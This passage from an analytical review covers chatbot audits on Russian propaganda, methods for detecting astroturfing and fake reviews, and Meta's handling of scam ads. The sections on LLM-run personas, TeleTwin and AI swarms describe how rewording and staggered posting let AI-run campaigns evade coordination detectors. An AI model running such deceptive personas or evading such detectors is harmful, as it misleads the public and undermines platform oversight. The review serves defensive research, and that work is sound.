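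The two studies' results are closer on how often answers linked to Pravda. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to Pravda stories with false claims. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 of 416 answers (8%), all in response to the NewsGuard questions or the obscure ones. Only four answers used the links to support the false claim, but about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credibility than it deserves.

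Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, for these links. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions, including those on well-covered subjects. This is good evidence that the network hasn't changed what models have generally learned about the war, but weaker evidence against planting documents for search tools to find. When someone invents an event, no reliable outlet has reported on it, so the false story starts out in a data void. Chatbots could therefore have cited Pravda because they found nothing better, and the campaign could still be working. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but think Pravda copies too indiscriminately to be doing so. They may be right about the operators' intentions, but careless copying on this scale will still fill some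 gaps.

Their sample is also smaller than it looks, since the 416 answers come from 13 questions asked 32 times each.

### Audits in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer audit that NPR ran with NewsGuard. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the claims roughly three-quarters of the time.

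| | NewsGuard, early 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of question | Neutral, leading, malicious | Neutral | Neutral, leading |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions for each chatbot | 45 | 13 | 30 |
| Result | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it | 5% supported the claim | About 75% debunked the claim |

The rise in debunking from 48% to about 75% doesn't measure how much the systems improved, because NPR left out the malicious prompts and used a different scoring rule. Newer models with better search have probably contributed to the rise. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it started with a direct, correct response, so a correction in the sixth paragraph did not qualify. Google objected that many "failed" answers contained useful context and that queries like those tested are rare.

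NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which neither 2025 audit did. It counted a search engine as failing if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Complete failures were less common for chatbots than for search engines, but more common for the AI summaries above search results. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which fits the data-void explanation.

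According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets. This is not the rate of false answers, since an answer may reasonably cite state media for what the Russian government says. Nilsson-Julien (2026), writing for Euronews, reports a clearer failure, in which chatbots cited an EU-sanctioned outlet for a claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

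These audits all measure what happens after someone asks about a planted claim. How many people are misled also depends on how many ask, which only the AI companies know. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

### Filtering out the propaganda

Blocking the network's sites may offer only limited protection. NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding new domains and that the same claims appear at their original sources. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested this defence on 2,183 pages that four search engines returned in January 2024, in nine languages, for queries about pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders judged that 18% of the pages supported the narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of these supporting pages, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

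LLMs that read the pages did better, with an F1 of 0.73 for the best one, but the smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it. Human coders made the same mistake, and their agreement was only moderate (an alpha of 0.54). Even a filter for deliberate propaganda therefore depends on judgments about what a text means, and some narratives are harder to judge than others. The coders disagreed on about 4% of pages for the narrative that the Ukrainian army is weak because of gay soldiers, and on 25% for the narrative that Russia's economy is stable and can prosper under sanctions.

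Developers can also filter the text they train models on. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this for *TildeOpen LLM*, a model for 34 European languages. They first excluded blocklisted sites but still found propaganda in the remaining text. They then sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This must also have removed honest Russian-language writing on the same subjects. A model trained on less text about the war probably has less knowledge to check a planted page against when its search tool returns one.

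## Investigations of exposed astroturfing campaigns

An astroturfing campaign distorts people's sense of what everyone else thinks. To do this, it needs many accounts, or at least many names. Because a single post rarely reveals a campaign, researchers have learned most from campaigns that a court, a prosecutor or a platform had already exposed. Researchers can use the list of accounts from an exposed campaign to test whether a given method would have found those accounts.

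### Scores for single accounts

Early work concentrated on social bots, which are software-run accounts that pose as people. A bot detector learns from accounts that people have labelled "bot" or "human" and then scores each new account. Botometer-v4, one of the best known, uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts, followers and timing. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, report that it had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.91 on about 32,000 bots and 43,000 humans. If those figures are for detecting bots, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. With the same error rates on a platform where one account in 20 is a bot, about half of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

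Schoch and colleagues point out that automated accounts are only a small part of modern astroturfing, so even a perfect bot detector would miss most of the accounts in a typical campaign. It would correctly classify an employee who types propaganda by hand as human. It would also flag automated accounts that deceive nobody, such as one that openly posts weather warnings.

The alternative is to look at how accounts behave together. In 2010, the system in *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* examined how a message was delivered instead of what it contained. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) explain in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* that this system left its users to decide whether the activity it flagged was astroturfing, because software could not easily determine intent.

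### Finding accounts that act too much alike

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) present a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. For example, it is normal for one account to change its username, but a group of accounts that pass the same usernames around is probably coordinated.

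The researcher begins by choosing a behaviour that a campaign would find hard to avoid, such as reposting the same posts, and discards accounts with too little activity to judge. Suppose four accounts remain, and between them they reposted seven posts:

| Post | Reposted by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (viral) | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 |
| 3 | A, B | 1 |
| 4 | A, B | 1 |
| 5 | B, C | 1 |
| 6 | C | 2 |
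| 7 | D | 2 |

The weights make rare posts count for more than popular ones:

weight = log₂(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that reposted it)

Everyone reposted the viral post, so it gets a weight of log₂(4 ÷ 4), or 0. (If an account shares an item several times, the method multiplies the weight by that number.) The similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists of weights:

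similarity = sum of squared weights of the posts they share ÷ (length of one list × length of the other)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is 1.73 for A, 2 for B and 2.24 for C. A and B share three posts of weight 1, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (1.73 × 2), or 0.87. B and C share one, so theirs is 1 ÷ (2 × 2.24), or 0.22. The other four pairs score zero. Without the weights, C and D would have scored 0.41 only because both reposted the same viral post.

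The researcher now keeps only the strongest links, here the one between A and B, and treats each group of connected accounts as a suspected cluster. Someone then has to read the cluster's posts.

Pacheco and colleagues applied this version to 11,669 accounts that had posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten reposts, kept the top 0.5% of links between accounts, and found one group promoting the White Helmets and another attacking them. In other cases they used different behaviour to link accounts. To find campaigns that reword their messages, they linked accounts that used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. To find cryptocurrency frauds that push up a coin's price with false tips, they linked accounts that repeatedly posted in the same half-hours.

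Bot scores were available for three of the five cases. Coordinated accounts were more likely than other accounts to have high scores, but in two of the three cases most coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

The method needs no labelled examples, which is a big advantage when the next campaign may not resemble the last. Its weakness is that it keeps the top 0.5% of links, so it always flags some group as most suspicious, even when nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggest testing each link against randomly shuffled data to see how often it would arise by chance, but they left that for later work. They relied on people to inspect the clusters, who found in the cryptocurrency case that most of the synchronised posts were coordinated advertising or spam about something else.

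### Campaigns known from courts and takedowns

Before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, the country's secret service ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens. Keller and colleagues studied accounts whose names investigators had retrieved from agents' laptops and which were later listed in court documents. These accounts are unusually good evidence because they were identified from those records, without detection software.

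Schoch and colleagues added the campaigns that Twitter had exposed up to February 2021, for a total of 46, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They based their expectations on principal–agent theory, which concerns people who hire others to act for them and cannot fully monitor them. An organiser wants the accounts to look like many different, convincing citizens, while the employees want to finish their shift and so paste the same message into several accounts. Close supervision would prevent this, but it is expensive.

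Schoch and colleagues linked two accounts if they posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if, at least ten times, they reposted the same message within a minute of each other. An account with at least one link counted as detected. On average, the method detected 74% of a campaign's accounts. Campaign accounts were also active during office hours and went quiet on the target country's days off. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, accounts posing as Trump supporters and accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists still formed one connected cluster.

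For six target audiences, the researchers also built comparison groups of ordinary users, matched to the campaign's accounts by country, level of activity and, in the stricter version, hashtags. In the American case, the method found more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the comparison users.

That 1% probably underestimates the rate for a whole platform. The comparison group was only as large as the campaign, and a user is wrongly flagged if he happens to match just one other person. In a conversation with 100 times as many users, he has 100 times as many chances of a match. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, only 45% of flagged accounts would belong to the campaign in a conversation where one account in 100 did.

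### The campaigns nobody caught

Careless astroturfing campaigns are easier to expose than careful ones, so testing a detection method only on exposed campaigns gives a biased estimate of how well it works. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 60 careless and 40 careful, and a method finds 80% of the accounts in each careless campaign but only 10% in each careful one. If the platform exposes 50 of the careless campaigns and 5 of the careful ones, the method will find an average of 74% of the accounts in the exposed campaigns, but only 52% across all 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

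If Twitter had used the same signals to find the campaigns, the test would be circular and the bias worse. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but there is some evidence against it. Twitter released data on an Iranian campaign in batches several months apart, although accounts in different batches had posted identical messages together. A search for identical posts should have caught them all at once. In *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), an account of eight campaigns, the same team also inferred that Twitter had not been looking for this pattern. The South Korean case avoids the circularity, but it is only one campaign, and it has the other bias because it was also a campaign that got caught.

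Researchers can also search a full archive of posts instead of starting from takedowns. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, used all the posts that X classified as Japanese from May 2024 to March 2026 and examined the accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. They called a text coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times, and an account coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. They found 734,173 coordinated accounts, which had published about 495 million posts.

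The posts were overwhelmingly non-political, and most of the reactions within the large cascades came from other coordinated accounts. Takedowns of state propaganda give a very different impression of what coordination usually looks like.

The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers stripped out emoji, links, spaces and similar elements. A rule that requires an exact match would miss nearly all of these posts.

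X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts by the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The difference supports the method, though X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may be looking for the same repetition as the method does. By design, this search also finds only crude campaigns.

### The net neutrality comments

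Astroturfing can also happen outside social media. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that kept internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated them for several years and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

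| Who submitted them | Position | Fake comments | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms, in a campaign that broadband companies paid for | For repeal | 8.5 million | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student | Against repeal | 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unknown | Against repeal | 1.6 million | Invented |

The broadband companies spent $4.2 million on their campaign to show widespread public support for repeal. The marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Instead they fabricated people's consent and submitted comments in their names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication, although there had been warning signs. This is an extreme case of the principal–agent problem, since the firms had promised genuine support but found it cheaper to fabricate.

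Software could easily have grouped comments with similar wording, but that is weak evidence of fakery in a public consultation, because advocacy groups on every side give their supporters a letter to sign. Checking names and addresses against public records might have exposed the student's invented identities, but it would have missed most of the marketing firms' fake comments, which used real people's details.

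The comments were deceptive because they used people's names without their consent. The text of a comment doesn't show whether the person named on it agreed, so the investigators subpoenaed the firms' emails and records. An agency without subpoena power could still ask a random sample of the people named whether they had sent the comments. This is slow, but a few hundred replies would be enough to reveal fraud on this scale.

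### Supporters who coordinate openly

Pacheco and colleagues grouped accounts with matching hashtags on one October day in 2018, and the largest cluster had 404 members. All of them were using Backfire Trump, an app that posted a message to Donald Trump from its users' accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. If the users installed the app because they wanted stricter gun laws, the cluster was an automated petition. A coordination detector can't distinguish such a petition from a botnet (a network of bots under one operator), and Pacheco and colleagues say their method doesn't measure intent or authenticity. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, accordingly separate coordinated behaviour, which outsiders can measure, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which also requires evidence that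 the accounts are fake.

How often a detector would confuse genuine coordination with astroturfing depends on which genuine groups a researcher uses for comparison. Vargas and colleagues complained that earlier work had no baseline of legitimate coordination, and used members of the US Congress, British members of parliament and academics as theirs. Schoch and colleagues rightly object that astroturfers don't imitate politicians, whose staff often run their accounts. Their own comparison is more relevant. They collected tweets from #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and found no more coordination than among random users.

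#allesindenArm was an easy case, though, because its participants wrote personal messages. A movement that gives its supporters a text to paste at an agreed time would look much more like the South Korean secret service's campaign.

Jakesch (2021), in *Trend Alert*, studied campaigns during an Indian general election in which organisers directed supporters to push chosen topics up Twitter's list of trends. The campaigns resembled astroturfing, but at least the occasional participants truly supported the cause, unlike the people the Chinese government pays to post. Jakesch still declines to call the campaigns grassroots, because they were neither spontaneous nor self-organised. India's ruling party seemed to benefit from them.

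This campaign fits only part of the definition of astroturfing. A reader who saw the topic trending would have been right to conclude that many people supported it, but wrong to conclude that they had all posted spontaneously. Whether that error justifies removing the posts is a political question, and the accounts at risk would belong to real citizens. A label such as "organised campaign" would correct the error without silencing anyone, provided the platform applied it to every party.

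### Personas written by language models

All these methods depend on repetition, but a language model can cheaply write a thousand different versions of one message. The best-documented early case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and promoted cryptocurrency scams. Yang and Menczer (*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, 2024) found it because some accounts had accidentally published the model's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model". Fox8 is thus another campaign discovered through its operator's mistakes, since a slightly more careful operator would have deleted those posts.

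Although the campaign's text was new, its accounts behaved like those in older campaigns, constantly reposting one another. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested a detector that looks for shared reposts, and it separated these accounts from human ones with an F1 of 0.99.

Experimental results on bot detection vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of work from 2019 to 2024, cites one study that detected bots with over 98% accuracy and another in which bots enhanced with language models evaded detection up to 29.6% of the time. Detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy in BotSim, a simulated botnet run by language models.

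#### Changes in behaviour

Ariyarathne and colleagues look for a signal that rewording doesn't remove. They write each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and further symbols for pauses, and cut the string into sessions wherever the account went quiet for a long time. Then they measure how much each session differs from the one before, using a compression program:

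distance = (size of both compressed together − smaller size alone) ÷ larger size alone

Suppose two sessions compress to 20 and 25 bytes separately. If they repeat each other, they might compress to 28 bytes together, which gives a distance of 0.32. If they have nothing in common, they take 45 bytes together and the distance is 1. People mostly change moderately from session to session. Some bots hardly change, while others change abruptly, perhaps because their operator has given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways.

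A classifier that used these distances had an average F1 of 0.88 on 32 state-backed campaigns. A detector based on synchronised activity scored 0.76, one based on shared hashtags 0.56 and one based on shared reposts 0.53. The last two did worse than a program that flagged every account, which would have scored 0.67 because half of the test accounts were ordinary users.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it judged each account after seeing the correct labels of all the other accounts in the same campaign. The general method behind the other detectors needs no labels. The researchers also reported the settings that worked best on the test data. The 0.88 is therefore good evidence that a platform that has found half of a campaign could use behaviour change to find the rest, but it is little evidence that a platform could find a campaign when it has not yet identified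 any of the accounts.

#### TeleTwin

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided the bias of exposed campaigns by creating their own. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, mostly channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then inserted fictional channels run by a language model into copies of this data, without posting anything on Telegram itself. Each fictional channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed an invented story. Because the researchers created the campaigns, they knew every channel involved.

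The table shows how well three kinds of detector ranked campaign channels above real ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector looks for | Campaign it handles | AUROC | After a cheap change by the organiser | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
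| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day, in each channel's own voice | 0.87 |

The detector based on meaning is clearly the best. It matched reworded posts, and even Russian posts with English ones. It scored 0.87 on the quiet campaign, which had 10 channels among up to 195 real ones, but on average fewer than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. A threshold low enough to catch eight of the campaign's ten channels would also flag 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32, so four flags in five would be wrong.

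The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence (public information about military events), but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups have only a handful of channels, so the exact percentages mean little. A plausible cause of the difference is that channels relaying the same news agencies publish similar posts all day, which the detector misclassifies as a campaign.

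Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a fully simulated Telegram, where a language model also imitated 100 of the real channels. Every detector failed because the simulated channels resembled one another so closely that the campaign no longer stood out. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of those as members of the campaign. It might also flag real people whom a campaign has persuaded, though this test included only simulated channels.

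These campaigns used new channels with two weeks of history, which may make them easier to spot than campaigns run from older accounts. On the other hand, the researchers tested each signal separately, and a platform can also see payment details, devices and internet addresses, which do not change when a model rewords a post. Investigators can use these details to link accounts and pool their posts.

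### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, is a forecast with policy proposals and reports no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues are concerned that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that coordinate among themselves, join communities and build a false consensus. Their 2025 preprint of the article lists five capabilities that would distinguish swarms from older botnets: coordination without a central script, infiltration of communities, evasion of detectors, constant testing of which messages work, and staying active for months or years.

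The technical side of the forecast is plausible. In research cited by Di Marco and colleagues, AI agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, and the TeleTwin results show that rewording and staggering already defeat the simpler detectors.

The harm is much less certain. In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments have found modest changes in attitude at most. They note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, and that the operation had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this to the limits of human labour, which language models remove. They may be right, but the operation could also have failed because strangers' posts rarely change anyone's vote, in which case more posts would not change the result.

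Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election. Several state-backed campaigns, however, held positions in the repost network from which a message could travel as far as it would from the best-connected users. The second result comes from a simulation that assumes every link is equally likely to pass a message on, so it measures the campaigns' opportunity to spread messages more than their actual effect.

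Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms run permanent, independently audited detectors for improbable coordination, and that users get optional tools to label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. They also want a UN-backed "AI Influence Observatory" to collect evidence and certify incidents, and regulation of the companies that sell fake engagement. An observatory could reduce the bias of relying on each platform's own takedowns, particularly if it published cases that platforms had missed. Regulating the sellers is also easier in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake post.

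Another proposal is to test detectors before each election on simulated networks full of AI agents. In TeleTwin, an early version of such a test, the simulated public was so uniform that detectors that worked on real data failed. A platform that tuned its detectors on a simulation like that could set the wrong thresholds for real users. Inserting artificial campaigns into real data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis also did, avoids this problem and is probably the better design for now.

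## Experiments and enforcement records on fraud detection

People who write fake reviews or run scam advertisements seldom admit it, so fraud research, like astroturfing research, has few confirmed cases to study. Psychologists and computer scientists get around this by asking people to lie, so they know which statements are lies. Companies and regulators have records of real frauds, but only of the ones somebody caught.

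### Hotel reviews written to order

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) commissioned 400 fake hotel reviews for a dollar each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They gave each writer the name and website of one hotel, and asked each writer to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a positive review that sounded like a real guest's. Each person could write only one review. The researchers rejected copied text, very short reviews and reviews of the wrong hotel.

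For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, with a similar spread of lengths. They couldn't be certain that these reviews were honest. To reduce the risk of including fakes, they chose the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews, whose owners gain least from buying one more, and left out reviews by first-time reviewers.

Three students then read 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the best of them clearly beat guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. They hardly agreed with one another either (Fleiss' kappa was 0.11). Programs did much better on the full collection:

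| Program judges by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, such as the share of nouns and pronouns | 73.0% |
| 80 categories of words, such as emotion, family and money | 76.8% |
| Single words and pairs of words | 89.6% |
| Words, pairs and the 80 categories together | 89.8% |

Ott and colleagues tested the programs only on hotels that were not in the training data. Words such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" were signs of an honest review, while "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" were signs of a fake one. They attribute this to fake reviewers having trouble describing a room they have never seen, and so writing about the trip and their companions instead.

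Other cues contradicted earlier research, in which psychologists had found that liars say "I" less often and use more negative words. The fake reviewers said "I" more often, perhaps to stress that they had really been there, and used more positive words, presumably because their task was to praise a hotel. A program trained on one kind of lie could therefore look for the wrong signs in another.

Paid fake reviews on real sites probably differ from the ones in these experiments. All the fake reviews came from Mechanical Turk and all the honest ones from TripAdvisor, so the programs may have partly learned to tell task workers from experienced travellers, much as Verma's classifiers learned to recognise Reuters. Professional fakers also write many reviews each. To imitate them, *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) had each worker write reviews under several user names, with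 six positive and six negative ones for every hotel, restaurant or product. Some reviews are also bought from real guests, who give five stars in return for a refund and can describe the hotel from experience.

Language models probably weaken the best cue further. A model trained on thousands of genuine hotel reviews can mention a small bathroom on the fourth floor without anyone having stayed there. The 90% figure is good evidence that amateurs who invent a hotel stay leave traces in their wording, but we can infer little from it about reviews that a model wrote.

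Half the reviews in the experiment were fake. On a site where only one review in 20 was fake, about two-thirds of the reviews that the best program flagged would be honest.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by people who don't exist or have no experience of the product, including AI-written ones. It also bans paying customers on condition that they write something positive. The rule doesn't depend on a review's wording, so an investigator enforcing it needs evidence about who wrote the review and who paid for it.

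### People as lie detectors

The students' poor results are typical. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The rates varied little from study to study.

People detect 47% of lies (their recall) and wrongly suspect 39% of true statements (their false-alarm rate). A person's suspicion therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by only about 1.2 (0.47 ÷ 0.39), whereas a flag from the best program in the hotel experiment multiplied the odds by almost 9. Experience doesn't seem to help people much. A meta-analysis of 108 studies found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and that people who were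 confident in their assessments were no more accurate than those who were doubtful.

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because lying produces few signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the cues that make people seem deceptive with the cues that actually accompany lies. The two sets overlapped a good deal, so Hartwig and Bond attributed the failures mainly to the weakness of the cues. An earlier meta-analysis of 158 possible cues had found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related.

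If this is right, training moderators to spot a liar's style won't achieve much. It may also do harm, because Bond and DePaulo found that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as an honest shopkeeper appealing against a ban would be. But the judges in these studies had only the statement and the speaker's delivery. An investigator can also check bank records, and software can check many records at once.

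### How a working filter decides

The filters companies run every day rely heavily on such records. A review site can look at how long an account has existed and whether the same text appears under other names. A filter for phishing (messages that imitate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or payment details) can check how recently someone registered the linked website and whether its login page copies a bank's. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages in transit. According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, it combines users' reports with machine learning that looks for fake accounts and bulk messaging. It bans tens of millions of accounts a month, often when no user has recently reported them.

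An advertising platform has even more evidence, since advertisers have to pay and usually link to a website. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one advertiser in 100 is a fraud, and that each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of fraud by the amount shown.

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1% |
| The account is new | 5 | 5% |
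| The ad links to a week-old website | 8 | 29% |
| A banned advertiser used the same payment card | 20 | 89% |
| Several users complain | 3 | 96% |

No single item in the table proves fraud, since every honest new shop also has a new account and a new website. Those two items tend to occur together, so the table overstates the evidence of fraud, and a real system has to learn from past cases how much each item adds to the others. The table doesn't include the wording of the ad.

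The last step is to compare the probability with a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, this advertiser would stay until the complaints arrived, or indefinitely if the company ignored them.

### Meta's 95% threshold

Meta is the best-documented example because Reuters reviewed a cache of its internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, the first of which appeared in November 2025. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that level had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Staff called these higher prices "penalty bids".

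Under the simple cost rule, a 95% threshold implies that banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one. A high threshold has some merit, since a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook could fail after a wrong ban. But if the ratings are accurate, nine in ten advertisers rated at 90% are frauds, and they can all keep advertising. The people they cheat bear most of the cost of letting them stay, while Meta bears part of the cost of a ban.

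A platform that moderately suspects an advertiser of fraud can charge them more instead of banning them. This should reduce the number of scam ads people see, but the platform also earns more from each one that runs. It could instead hold the ads until the advertiser proves their identity, which would delay honest advertisers but require fraudulent ones to reveal who they are.

Meta disputes much of the account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

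| Reuters' account of the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true figure was lower; Meta gave no new one |
| In early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
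| Leaders decided to do more vetting only when regulators were about to act | This is not company policy |
| Penalty bids made up for some of the revenue lost from scam ads | The aim was to reduce scam ads, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |

The $16 billion covers illegal gambling and banned products as well as scams. A narrower estimate is $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff believed its users saw these ads 15 billion times a day.

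If the limit on lost revenue applied, it may have mattered more than the threshold. The limit was about $135 million for the first half of 2025, while Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser, it could have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

Other rules kept suspects on the platform. According to the documents, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. In 2023, staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

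### Rules that miss obvious scams

Ambiguous language causes trouble here too, this time in the platform's own rules. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Those included an offer of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. In another case, an account in the name of Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads, and staff noted that current policies would not flag it. (Meta says it removed the ads for other reasons.)

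An honest shop can offer 80% off, so banning every such offer would block real sales. A scammer takes the money and doesn't deliver. This happens after the ad has run, which is a strong reason to use information about the advertiser.

Horwitz tested the system himself by placing ads with the help of agencies, which he had told that he meant to break Meta's rules. The ads asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, an annual rate of more than 14,000%. More than 20,000 people saw them, and he received over three dozen inquiries, which he answered by explaining that he was a reporter. Meta's software generated suggestions for improving the ads, one of which referred to "our proven system".

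Through the agencies, Horwitz rented accounts that belonged to Meta's large Chinese partners. Meta's systems often shut down an ordinary advertiser's flagged ads immediately, as he confirmed in an early test, but flagged ads from these partners stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. One reporter's purchase of a few hundred dollars' worth of ads can't show how often such ads get through, but the difference in treatment suggests that better detection software alone would not have stopped them.

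Meta's record on ads from China supports this. Its staff calculated that scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content produced about 19% of its advertising revenue from the country. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

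### Checking who the advertiser is

A banned fraudster can return the same day if he needs only a new email address. Requiring advertisers to verify their identity makes returning harder. Taiwan made verification compulsory for all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed everything the company earned in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

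In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that over the following year, investment scams fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%. The two results are hard to compare because the ministry counted only those categories, and it had also built its own software to scan ads and opened a website where citizens could report them.

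Some of the fraud moved to other countries because, when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed his ads more often in the other places he had chosen. A Taiwanese regulator would have recorded a success, even though users elsewhere saw more scams. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be worldwide to reduce fraud overall. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, and Meta decided against it at the time.

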